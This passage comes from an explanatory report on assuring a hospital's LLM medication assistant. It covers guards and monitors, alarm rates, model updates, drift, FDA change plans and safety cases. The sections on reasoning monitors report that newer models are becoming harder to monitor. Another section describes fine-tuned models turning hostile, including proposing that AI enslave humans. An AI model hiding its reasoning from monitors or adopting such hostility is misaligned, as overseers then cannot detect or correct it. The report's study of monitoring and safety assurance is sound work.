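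The tests used maths problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral 7B 26%. The simple monitor kept false alarms within the chosen limits, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. In some settings the e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the simple monitor. The simple monitor raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, early enough to stop a user from reading the rest.

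The same method can limit missed errors instead of false alarms if the calibration set consists of wrong outputs. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed errors, false alarms became frequent, more so for Claude than for Mistral. The monitor also uses the same threshold at every step, although a verifier's scores may change systematically as an answer gets longer.

### Why most alarms are false

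Even an accurate guard raises mostly false alarms when harmful drafts are rare. Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, d the share of harmful drafts that the guard detects, and a the share of harmless drafts that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

d × h / (d × h + a × (1 − h)).

Suppose one draft in 10,000 is harmful, and the guard detects 95% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With 2,000 drafts a day, the hospital gets about 20 alarms a day, of which roughly one in 106 is for a harmful draft. Over a year, the guard detects on average 69 of 73 harmful drafts and raises about 7,300 false alarms.

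Reviewing twenty alarms would take only about 47 minutes a day at 2.33 minutes each, the time taken by the unaided junior pharmacists in China. The greater danger is that staff who see only one real alarm every five days will learn to dismiss all alarms. If they dismissed half of the real ones, the guard would in effect stop about 48% of harmful drafts instead of 95%.

Half of the alarms would be real only if the guard wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless draft in 10,500. A second check of the flagged drafts is a more practical improvement. If it clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about two alarms a day remain, and one in 12 is real. The two checks together then detect 90% of harmful drafts. This calculation assumes that the checks err independently, which is unlikely if both are LLMs reading the same note.

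Adding more guards side by side increases false alarms. Three guards that each wrongly flag 1% of drafts could produce up to 60 false alarms a day. The hospital can reduce the burden by withholding only drafts that break a definite rule, and using less certain alarms to highlight part of a draft for the pharmacist.

### What happens after a guard blocks an action

When a guard blocks a draft, the pharmacist can take over, but an LLM agent working alone has to find another, permitted way to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline or shop customers. The agents have to follow rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking.

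The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 conversations. In the basic design, the model's actions took effect immediately. In another, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier with the rules in its instructions. The verifier could reject an action and explain why, and the agent could then try again. A third design had a verifier without the specific rules.

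In the best case, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and business, the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule:

| Model and business | Finished, no verifier | Finished, verifier with rules | Finished safely, no verifier | Finished safely, verifier with rules |
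|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier tax is the extra work. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without.

Dantas and colleagues list this study as evidence that enforcement reduces the share of tasks finished safely. The table doesn't support that, because the share was already close to zero without a verifier and never fell when the researchers added one. The study is better evidence that blocking bad actions doesn't make a weak agent competent.

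The 94.1% is also hard to reconcile with violations in nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B finished. Most of its violations in the shop involved invented data, such as made-up customer numbers. Sah and colleagues point out that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining whether a number came from the records, so it probably missed many of these violations. They propose using ordinary software to check every identifier against the records the agent has retrieved. The hospital could apply the same check to patient numbers, weights and test results.

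Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better from a block. The guard's design also matters. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted action as it writes, instead of rejecting a forbidden one afterwards. On airline and retail tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its rate of useful task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

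### Warning before a rule is broken

A monitor that predicts unsafe situations can give an agent more time to avoid them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from earlier runs how often an agent moves from one situation to another. For a household robot, a situation might be defined by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.

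Suppose the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. In earlier runs, the robot came back at the next step 60% of the time, stayed away within the time limit 30% of the time and exceeded the limit 10% of the time. The chance that it exceeds the limit before coming back is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance that it stays safe. A monitor with a 90% safety threshold would step in, while one with a 70% threshold would wait.

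Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Both interventions in the table used the 90% threshold:

| What the monitor did | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warned the agent and let it reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings reduced unsafe outcomes by 65%, but about one task in seven still ended unsafely. Stopping the agent was much safer but left it almost useless. A hospital that withholds every doubtful draft would face a similar trade-off.

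The same method predicted traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator, where the driving software was not an LLM. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no alarms on safe drives and its longest warning was 15.8 seconds, but in one collision scenario it gave only a third of a second. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning rose to 38.7 seconds, but every safe drive also set off an alarm.

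The evidence for all these guards is thin. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims about the safety of LLM agents and gave seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The claims about the verifier tax, advance warnings and perfect compliance are among the seven, and each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. A hospital could use this research to choose a design, but it would have to measure detection and false alarm rates on its own drafts.

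### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. The medication assistant might write that the patient's weight is missing and it will assume 70 kg, while the draft shows only a dose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in this approach alongside other safety methods. It warned that the approach misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less effective.

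By late 2026, there were signs that models were becoming harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out any working, so their text shows less of how they reached the answer. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

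Developers have found the same in their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey writes that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. While that work is unfinished, a hospital shouldn't rely on them as its main safeguard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

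These findings mostly concern agents that might act against their instructions, but they also apply to ordinary mistakes. The hospital has good reason to withhold a draft if the assistant writes in its reasoning that it guessed the patient's weight. A draft may still be wrong when the reasoning looks sound, because the assistant may not have written down the step where it made the mistake. With a closed model, the hospital also depends on the provider to monitor the model's internal activity. The dose and allergy rules avoid both problems because they need only the order and the patient's record.

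## Handling model updates, changing use and incidents

The hospital's test results, alarm thresholds and measured catch rates apply to one version of the medication assistant and the notes doctors wrote at the time. After release, the provider may change the model, the hospital may change its drug list, and doctors may change how they write notes. Any of these changes can make some of the evidence outdated.

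### What the hospital has to fix and record

Zhao separates changes to the service from changes to the operational profile and the oracle, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. For example, if the hospital replaces the LLM judge that marks drafts, the measured failure rate may change even though the assistant is the same.

The service includes much more than the model's weights:

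| Part | What to record | A change that could undo the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, not a label such as "latest" | The provider points the label at a new model |
| System prompt (the hospital's standing instructions) | The full text | Someone adds "be brief", and the drafts lose their warnings |
| Retrieval data | A dated copy of the drug list | A new entry gives a concentration where the others give a dose |
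| Tools | The version of each tool and what it returned | The laboratory system starts to report kidney results in another unit |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | A lower length limit cuts off the last drug |
| Serving software | Software version, hardware, number format, caching | The provider lowers the precision of the arithmetic |
| Guards and routing | Rules, thresholds, which model receives which note | At busy times, some notes go to a smaller model |

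The hospital can number each combination and store that number with every order. With a closed model, the hospital can record only what the provider discloses, and providers usually disclose the least about the serving software.

### Why the same prompt can give different drafts

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Even at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports asking the open-weight model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

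The cause is rounding combined with server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch and splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, so other people's traffic affects the order of the additions in the hospital's request. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

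Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed controls only the random sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Caching, in which the server reuses earlier calculations for the start of a prompt, is another cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied it by sending requests one at a time, so batches couldn't vary. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

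When the program samples at random, these numerical differences have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). The hospital should therefore expect the most variation in drafts where the model gives two doses similar probabilities.

Deterministic serving keeps the order of the additions the same for every batch size. It made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but it is slower. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that this approach can cut the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer slowed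 ten others in the same batch, and total output fell by 56%.

*CoRun* processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answers. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the earlier deterministic method. Its guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software version and number format, so the hospital would have to keep the whole installation to reproduce an old case exactly.

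The slowdown matters less to a hospital that runs its own model. With 2,000 drafts a day, a note arrives every 43 seconds on average, so the hospital could process notes one at a time with caching switched off. A hospital that uses a closed model can only ask the provider for deterministic serving. Deterministic serving makes it much easier to compare two versions or investigate an error, although it doesn't correct wrong drafts.

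### When the provider changes or retires the model

Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 found large differences between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart. In the first version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that all the test numbers were prime. The March model nearly always answered yes and the June model nearly always answered no, whether or not the number was prime. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test made this look like a loss of ability. A hospital's regression test, which checks whether an update has broken anything that used to work, therefore needs to include both patients who should get a drug and patients who shouldn't.

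When the provider announces a new version, the hospital has three choices.

A safety-critical system can stay on a pinned model version, a dated one that the provider promises not to change. This preserves most of the assurance evidence until the provider retires that version, a deadline that open-weight models don't have.

The hospital can repeat the full acceptance test of 30,000 drafts, which takes 15 days of output and about 1,165 hours of marking. If the provider gives 60 days' notice, marking would occupy three or four pharmacists full time until the deadline. The new version may also fail the test, so the hospital needs a plan for working without the assistant.

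The hospital can instead retest selectively. In conventional software, engineers trace which functions depend on a changed line and test those. This still works for some components around the model. If the hospital corrects the entry for one drug, it can concentrate its tests on notes that involve that drug. Nobody can trace a change in the weights this way, because the model uses largely the same weights for every draft.

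The hospital can instead select which drafts to re-mark by comparing outputs. It runs the new version on the 30,000 notes from the old test, and ordinary software compares the orders. Where the drug, dose, unit, route and frequency all match, the pharmacists' earlier verdict still applies. If 8% of the drafts differ, the pharmacists have 2,400 to mark, which takes about 93 hours instead of 1,165. This works only if the old notes still resemble current ones and the guidelines haven't changed. The hospital should also run the old version twice, because some of the differences may come from variation between runs rather than the update.

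A provider may also make changes without notice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy for makers of medical AI, proposes repeating a fixed test every night. If an update breaks 1% of cases, a nightly test of 300 notes has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks one case in 10,000, the chance is 3%, and repeating the same 300 notes the next night doesn't raise that chance.

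#### A better score with new errors

Suppose an update raises the share of correct drafts from 97% to 98%. It fixes 2% of all cases and breaks 1%. For a day's 2,000 orders, this means:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 1,920 | 20 | 1,940 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

The update cuts errors from 60 to 40 a day, but 20 of those 40 are in orders that the old version got right. The pharmacists have learned where the old version went wrong, and may not look for mistakes in the new places. If they catch 90% of the familiar errors but only half of the new ones, the number that reach patients doubles from six a day to twelve, of which two are familiar and ten are new. To do no worse than before, the pharmacists would have to catch at least 80% of the new errors.

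A small test may not show that the update is an improvement. In 1,000 notes, the hospital would expect 20 fixed cases and 10 broken ones. If the update were equally likely to fix or break a case, a split at least that uneven among 30 changed cases would occur about 10% of the time.

The average also does not reflect severity. One new tenfold overdose could outweigh all 40 corrections if the corrected errors were minor. Pharmacists should therefore read every case that only the updated model gets wrong, and the hospital could decide in advance to reject any update that introduces a severe error in the test.

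### Side effects of fine-tuning

Updates often involve further training, and a hospital may fine-tune an open-weight model itself. This training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B.

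In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class, so the model had apparently learned from the implied intent as well as the code. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in a newer model, GPT-4.1.

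In a 2025 study closer to the hospital's situation, Turner and colleagues trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The damage may be reversible, since OpenAI researchers found in the same year that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in a model with this problem.

Betley and Turner trained models on deliberately bad data, whereas a hospital would train on real orders, most of them right. Their experiments don't show that a small share of honest mistakes would have the same effect. Qi's results are more worrying for a hospital because Qi's training data were harmless. After fine-tuning, the hospital should repeat its whole test, including the refusals and contradictory notes, not just measure whether the doses improved.

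### Drift in notes, users and outcomes

Even if the assistant stays exactly the same, its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift.

Changes in the notes are the easiest to detect because the hospital has every note as soon as a doctor writes it. The hospital can compare each week's mix of wards, drugs and note lengths with the mix in the test. It can also monitor the unfamiliar-input detector, which is set to flag about 1% of notes like those in the test, or 20 a day. If the detector starts to flag 60 a day, something has changed, though it may only be the layout of a form.

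Changes in users' behaviour are harder to interpret. Suppose pharmacists used to edit 6% of drafts and now edit 3%. The drafts may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped reading them carefully. Planting known errors in some drafts can show whether the pharmacists still catch them. Doctors may also start leaving out details because they assume the assistant will find them elsewhere in the record.

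Outcomes matter most, but they are often known late. A patient who didn't get a needed anticoagulant may develop a clot weeks later and go to another hospital. If the hospital counts clots within 90 days, the figures for January aren't complete until the end of April, and recent months look safer than they are. By the time a fault shows up in the figures, the assistant may have drafted another 180,000 orders.

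Sometimes nobody learns whether a model's output caused harm, or would have. When a pharmacist corrects a draft, nobody sees what effect the original would have had, and when a patient on many drugs dies, the doctors may not suspect the dose. Complaints and reports don't supply the missing information because, as Zhao notes, users give feedback selectively.

To avoid waiting for outcomes, the hospital can have a panel mark a random sample of drafts each month, including ones that pharmacists approved. Suppose 1% of drafts normally contain an error, and the panel marks 1,000, which takes about 39 hours. If the hospital investigates whenever the panel finds 17 or more drafts with errors, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal months and detect the problem in about 78% of months when the error rate has doubled. But harmful drafts may be as rare as one in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000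 will usually contain none. The hospital therefore has to assume that harmful errors become more common when ordinary ones do, which may not be true.

This limit also affects policy. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks in the paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. The monitoring options include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that premarket studies test one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring does catch problems that no earlier study could have revealed, but it is weakest for rare, severe errors whose outcomes appear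 late. It can therefore replace evidence about common errors more safely than evidence about overdoses.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to go back to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the agency review certain changes in advance, so the manufacturer can later make them without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

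- a detailed description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans
- a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For example, the maker of a network that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The protocol could state how the maker will collect the images, which sealed test set it will use, and the minimum share of fractures the new version must find.

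This guidance, which the FDA reissued in final form in August 2025, recommends these steps but does not require them. The agency had authorised its first such plans by 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised principles for other countries' regulators.

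Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the 43 reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers couldn't identify why so few manufacturers use the plans.

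#### Do the plans fit a model that someone else updates?

The guidance divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A manufacturer that builds its device on another company's LLM can write the parts on performance evaluation and update procedures, but it doesn't control data management or retraining. It also can't describe a specific planned change if it doesn't know what the provider will release next.

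The manufacturer could instead describe the change as one it makes itself, replacing version A with version B from the same provider if B passes a stated test on sealed cases and causes no new severe errors. This is reasonable if the manufacturer decides when the new version enters service, as it can with a pinned or open-weight model. It doesn't work for a silent update, because patients would be exposed to the new version before it was tested.

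The FDA hasn't settled the matter. Innolitics reports that the agency's discussion paper mentions PCCPs as one way to handle changes and has a separate question about changes made by the model's developer. According to Covington, the agency also asks which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect such changes. It suggests that LLM providers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite, including commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

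Comments closed on October 19, 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, but Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. Until then, a hospital can use the three-part plan as a template for its own updates, whether or not the FDA regulates its assistant.

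### Reporting and investigating incidents

US rules require hospitals to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. Hospitals normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The LLM's provider is often a different company, so someone has to notify it separately.

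A hospital should also collect reports of near misses, such as an overdose that the pharmacist caught. Near misses are far more common than injuries and can reveal the same fault earlier. Each report should include the configuration number, the note, the draft, any alarms and what the pharmacist did. Staff may report fewer errors when they are busy, so the number of reports can't be used as a failure rate.

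The investigation is harder because the model's output varies between runs. If an error occurs in 5% of runs on a particular note, a single rerun will probably give a correct draft and wrongly suggest that the model was not at fault. Investigators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. They should also search past orders for similar notes, since the same fault may have affected other patients.

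#### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In September 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of why users had complained for several weeks that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults, none of them in the models' weights.

From August 5, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second was a configuration error that made unlikely tokens too probable, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a compiler bug that disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens.

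Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' reports look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Afterwards, the company developed more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the live service.

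Pinning the model version would not have protected the hospital, because the version label and the weights stayed the same. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests would have affected about 16 of the hospital's drafts a day. In a nightly test of 300 notes, it would have affected only two or three, and some of those might still have produced correct drafts. The pharmacists' reports could have been the first clear sign of the fault. The hospital could help the provider find the cause without sending it patient records by writing invented notes that trigger the same error and sending those with the exact times of the failures.

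## Building the safety argument and getting approval

The hospital now has a hazard analysis, test results, measured catch rates and a plan for updates. To get approval, it has to present a safety case, which explains how these together show that the risk is acceptable, in a form that an outsider can challenge.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "at most one draft in 10,000 is harmful". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as marked test results. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Finding no harmful drafts among 30,000 supports the claim only if the notes were a random sample from the operational profile, the pharmacists marked the drafts correctly and the live service behaves like the tested version.

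Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals" and pieces of evidence "solutions". They split a large goal into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. A small diamond marks a goal that still has no support.

Safety cases suit regulators who set goals and leave the methods to industry. Habli and colleagues recount how Britain extended this approach from nuclear power to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and recently to residential towers after the Grenfell fire of 2017. Developers usually know a fast-changing technology better than the regulator does, and detailed rules for it soon go out of date.

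A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a safety case. The official review found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and industries adopt them mainly because the idea seems sound.

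### A short safety case for the medication assistant

The hospital's main claim might be that, on the listed adult wards and with a pharmacist checking every draft, at most one draft in 100,000 leads to a harmful order reaching a patient. This claim rests on eight smaller ones. The middle column lists the evidence the hospital would hope to have.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | Can current evidence support it? |
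|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital has found the important hazards | Ward staff and engineers did an STPA and compared it with past incidents | Partly. Nobody can show that the list is complete |
| 2. The guard blocks doses above the ceiling and drugs on the allergy list | Engineers reviewed and tested its code, which is ordinary software | Yes, if the patient's records are right |
| 3. At most one draft in 10,000 is harmful | A panel found no harmful draft in 30,000 random ones | Yes, for similar notes and for errors the panel can recognise |
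| 4. Pharmacists catch at least 90% of harmful drafts | They caught planted errors during normal work | **No.** Experiments on similar tasks found lower rates, with far more frequent errors |
| 5. The live model behaves like the tested one | The hospital fixed the version and repeats a test every night | **No** for a closed model. Largely yes for an open-weight model on the hospital's computers |
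| 6. The model copes with unusual notes that the tests missed | The provider's training data and methods give reason to expect it | **No.** The hospital can't inspect the data |
| 7. The hospital would notice a rise in harmful errors in time | A panel marks a sample every month, and staff report incidents | **No** for rare, severe errors |
| 8. Patients stay safe when the assistant gives no draft | Staff practised working without it | Yes |

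Claims 3 and 4 together give the figure in the main claim, as in the risk budget. Doubts about the claims add up. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of these two claims, its confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%. With eight claims and a 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the whole case could reach 40%.

The hospital could strengthen claim 4 itself by testing its pharmacists with planted errors. If they caught 29 in a row, the hospital could be 95% confident that their catch rate for errors of that kind is above 90%. The test still wouldn't show how well they do when real errors are very rare. More testing won't settle claim 6, because that claim concerns notes outside the tests.

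### Assurance 2.0

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby have been developing a method called Assurance 2.0 since 2020, partly to counter this. It requires the team to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong.

For claim 3, one defeater is that every pharmacist on the panel trained at the same hospital and overlooks the same omissions. The team could answer it by having outside specialists write their own orders for a sample of the notes without seeing the drafts. If the specialists find omissions that the panel missed, the defeater stands, and the team must change the claim or the system. If nobody can resolve a defeater, the team records it as a residual doubt and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor can then see which objections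 the team considered and add others.

Assurance 2.0 also limits the kinds of steps an argument may take and requires a justification for each step. One kind, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. The hospital uses substitution when it tests a stored version of the assistant and draws a conclusion about the live service. Claim 5 justifies this step, so a gap in claim 5 also undermines the conclusion drawn from the tests.

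To weigh evidence, assessors ask how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose 90% of the models that are good enough for the ward score above 95% on a medical exam, but so do 80% of the models that aren't. The ratio for such a score is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which would move an assessor from even odds to only 53% confidence that a model is good enough. A ratio below 1 would lower the assessor's confidence. Now suppose an assistant produces 30,000 drafts without a harmful error. The chance of this is 74% if it makes a harmful error once in 100,000 drafts, but 5% if it makes one in 10,000. The ratio is about 15, which would move the assessor from even odds to 94% confidence in the lower error rate.

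For most evidence, the assessors must estimate these probabilities by judgment, so an exact ratio can give a false impression of precision. Comparing them is still useful because it helps identify evidence that a bad model would also produce. The search for defeaters has the same weakness as hazard analysis, since the team can record only the doubts that someone thinks of. Teams using the method are supposed to continue until they believe no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is very hard to meet for a model whose training data nobody on the team has seen.

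### York's BIG argument

The eight claims are almost entirely about errors. A hospital could satisfy all of them with an assistant that works worse for patients whose notes come through an interpreter. The BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded), from the University of York, makes room for such concerns. It balances safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrates the technical and social evidence, and grounds both in established safety practice. Its four parts are:

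- an ethics argument, which explains the trade-offs and why the people affected should accept them
- a system safety argument, which covers hazards, human oversight, guards and the rest of the system around the model
- an argument for each model trained for one purpose, based on AMLAS
- an argument for each general-purpose model, based on capability tests, independent audits and attacks by hired testers.

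For the medication assistant, the pharmacists and the dose rules belong in the system safety argument. A classifier that the hospital trained to spot unfamiliar notes would need the third kind of argument, and the LLM would need the fourth.

The parts depend on each other. In Habli and colleagues' example, a system recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians identify a danger, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, and engineers then penalise the model for that choice during training. A hospital using a closed LLM can identify the danger but can't change the training. The BIG argument has a place for the provider's evidence, but the hospital still has to obtain it.

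### The goals left open in the Talk2Drive argument

Feakins and colleagues used GSN to draw their safety argument for LLM-assisted steering and marked the parts they couldn't complete. The top goal places the feature in a particular vehicle and domain. Below that, the argument covers one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes: a misaligned model and slow responses.

| Goal | What the carmaker would have to show | Why it remains open |
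|---|---|---|
| G2.6 | Evaluation and fine-tuning control misalignment | The models made consistent errors when turning speech into commands, so the carmaker would need to fine-tune them for the vehicle |
| G2.7 | A safety monitor limits the remaining errors | It is unclear how such a monitor would work |
| G3 | The system responds in time | Most of the tested models were too slow for safe steering |

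In a conventional safety case, a favourable average might have hidden these gaps. The one refused stop command is enough to cast doubt on a claim that the models are suitable. Carmakers could also reuse the structure to check which goals a smaller or faster model meets.

Meeting all three goals wouldn't be enough to make the car safe, because the argument covers only two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. It doesn't cover a car that steers on time but into the wrong lane. Feakins and colleagues list other problems that a full case would have to address, including hidden instructions in the input and models that agree too readily with the user. They also note that existing standards lack guidance on how to assure that a model's interpretation of the road stays consistent from one moment to the next.

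### Safety cases for models without a fixed use

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted safety cases for a different purpose, to decide whether to release a model at all. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and AISI made them a research topic in 2024. A typical claim is that the model can't give a novice substantial help with a cyberattack.

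Two papers from 2024 set out the reasons for using safety cases for AI, and both cite their use in other industries. Clymer and colleagues wanted a structured way to decide whether a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing one, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite being capable. Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough, whether for their own decisions or for a regulator. AISI's researchers have since written partial safety cases, which they call sketches and templates, and even these can show which evidence is missing.

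Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that frontier AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases mostly consist of an argument, made at the point of release, that tests found no unacceptable behaviour. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence.

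Feakins and colleagues also find faults in particular arguments. One sketch offers evidence that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, but the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. Feakins and colleagues conclude that developers can't appeal to the experience of safety-critical industries unless they adopt those industries' methods.

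Developers have good reasons to argue for a model's safety before they know every context in which it will be used. A release decision can't wait for every deployer's hazard analysis, and no hospital would examine whether the model helps someone on another continent attack a power grid. The developer can also specify a setting, such as a public chat service with certain safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues' definition refers to "a particular setting".

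The criticism about timing is harder to answer, because developers control the data and the training and could document both. They could, for example, explain how they filtered dangerous material before training and whether that worked. The dispute is also narrower than it looks, because Feakins and colleagues want better frontier safety cases and consider the existing tests a useful part of them. A fuller record of training would help the hospital with claim 6, though a case limited to catastrophic misuse would still leave out dosing errors.

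### The rules in late 2026

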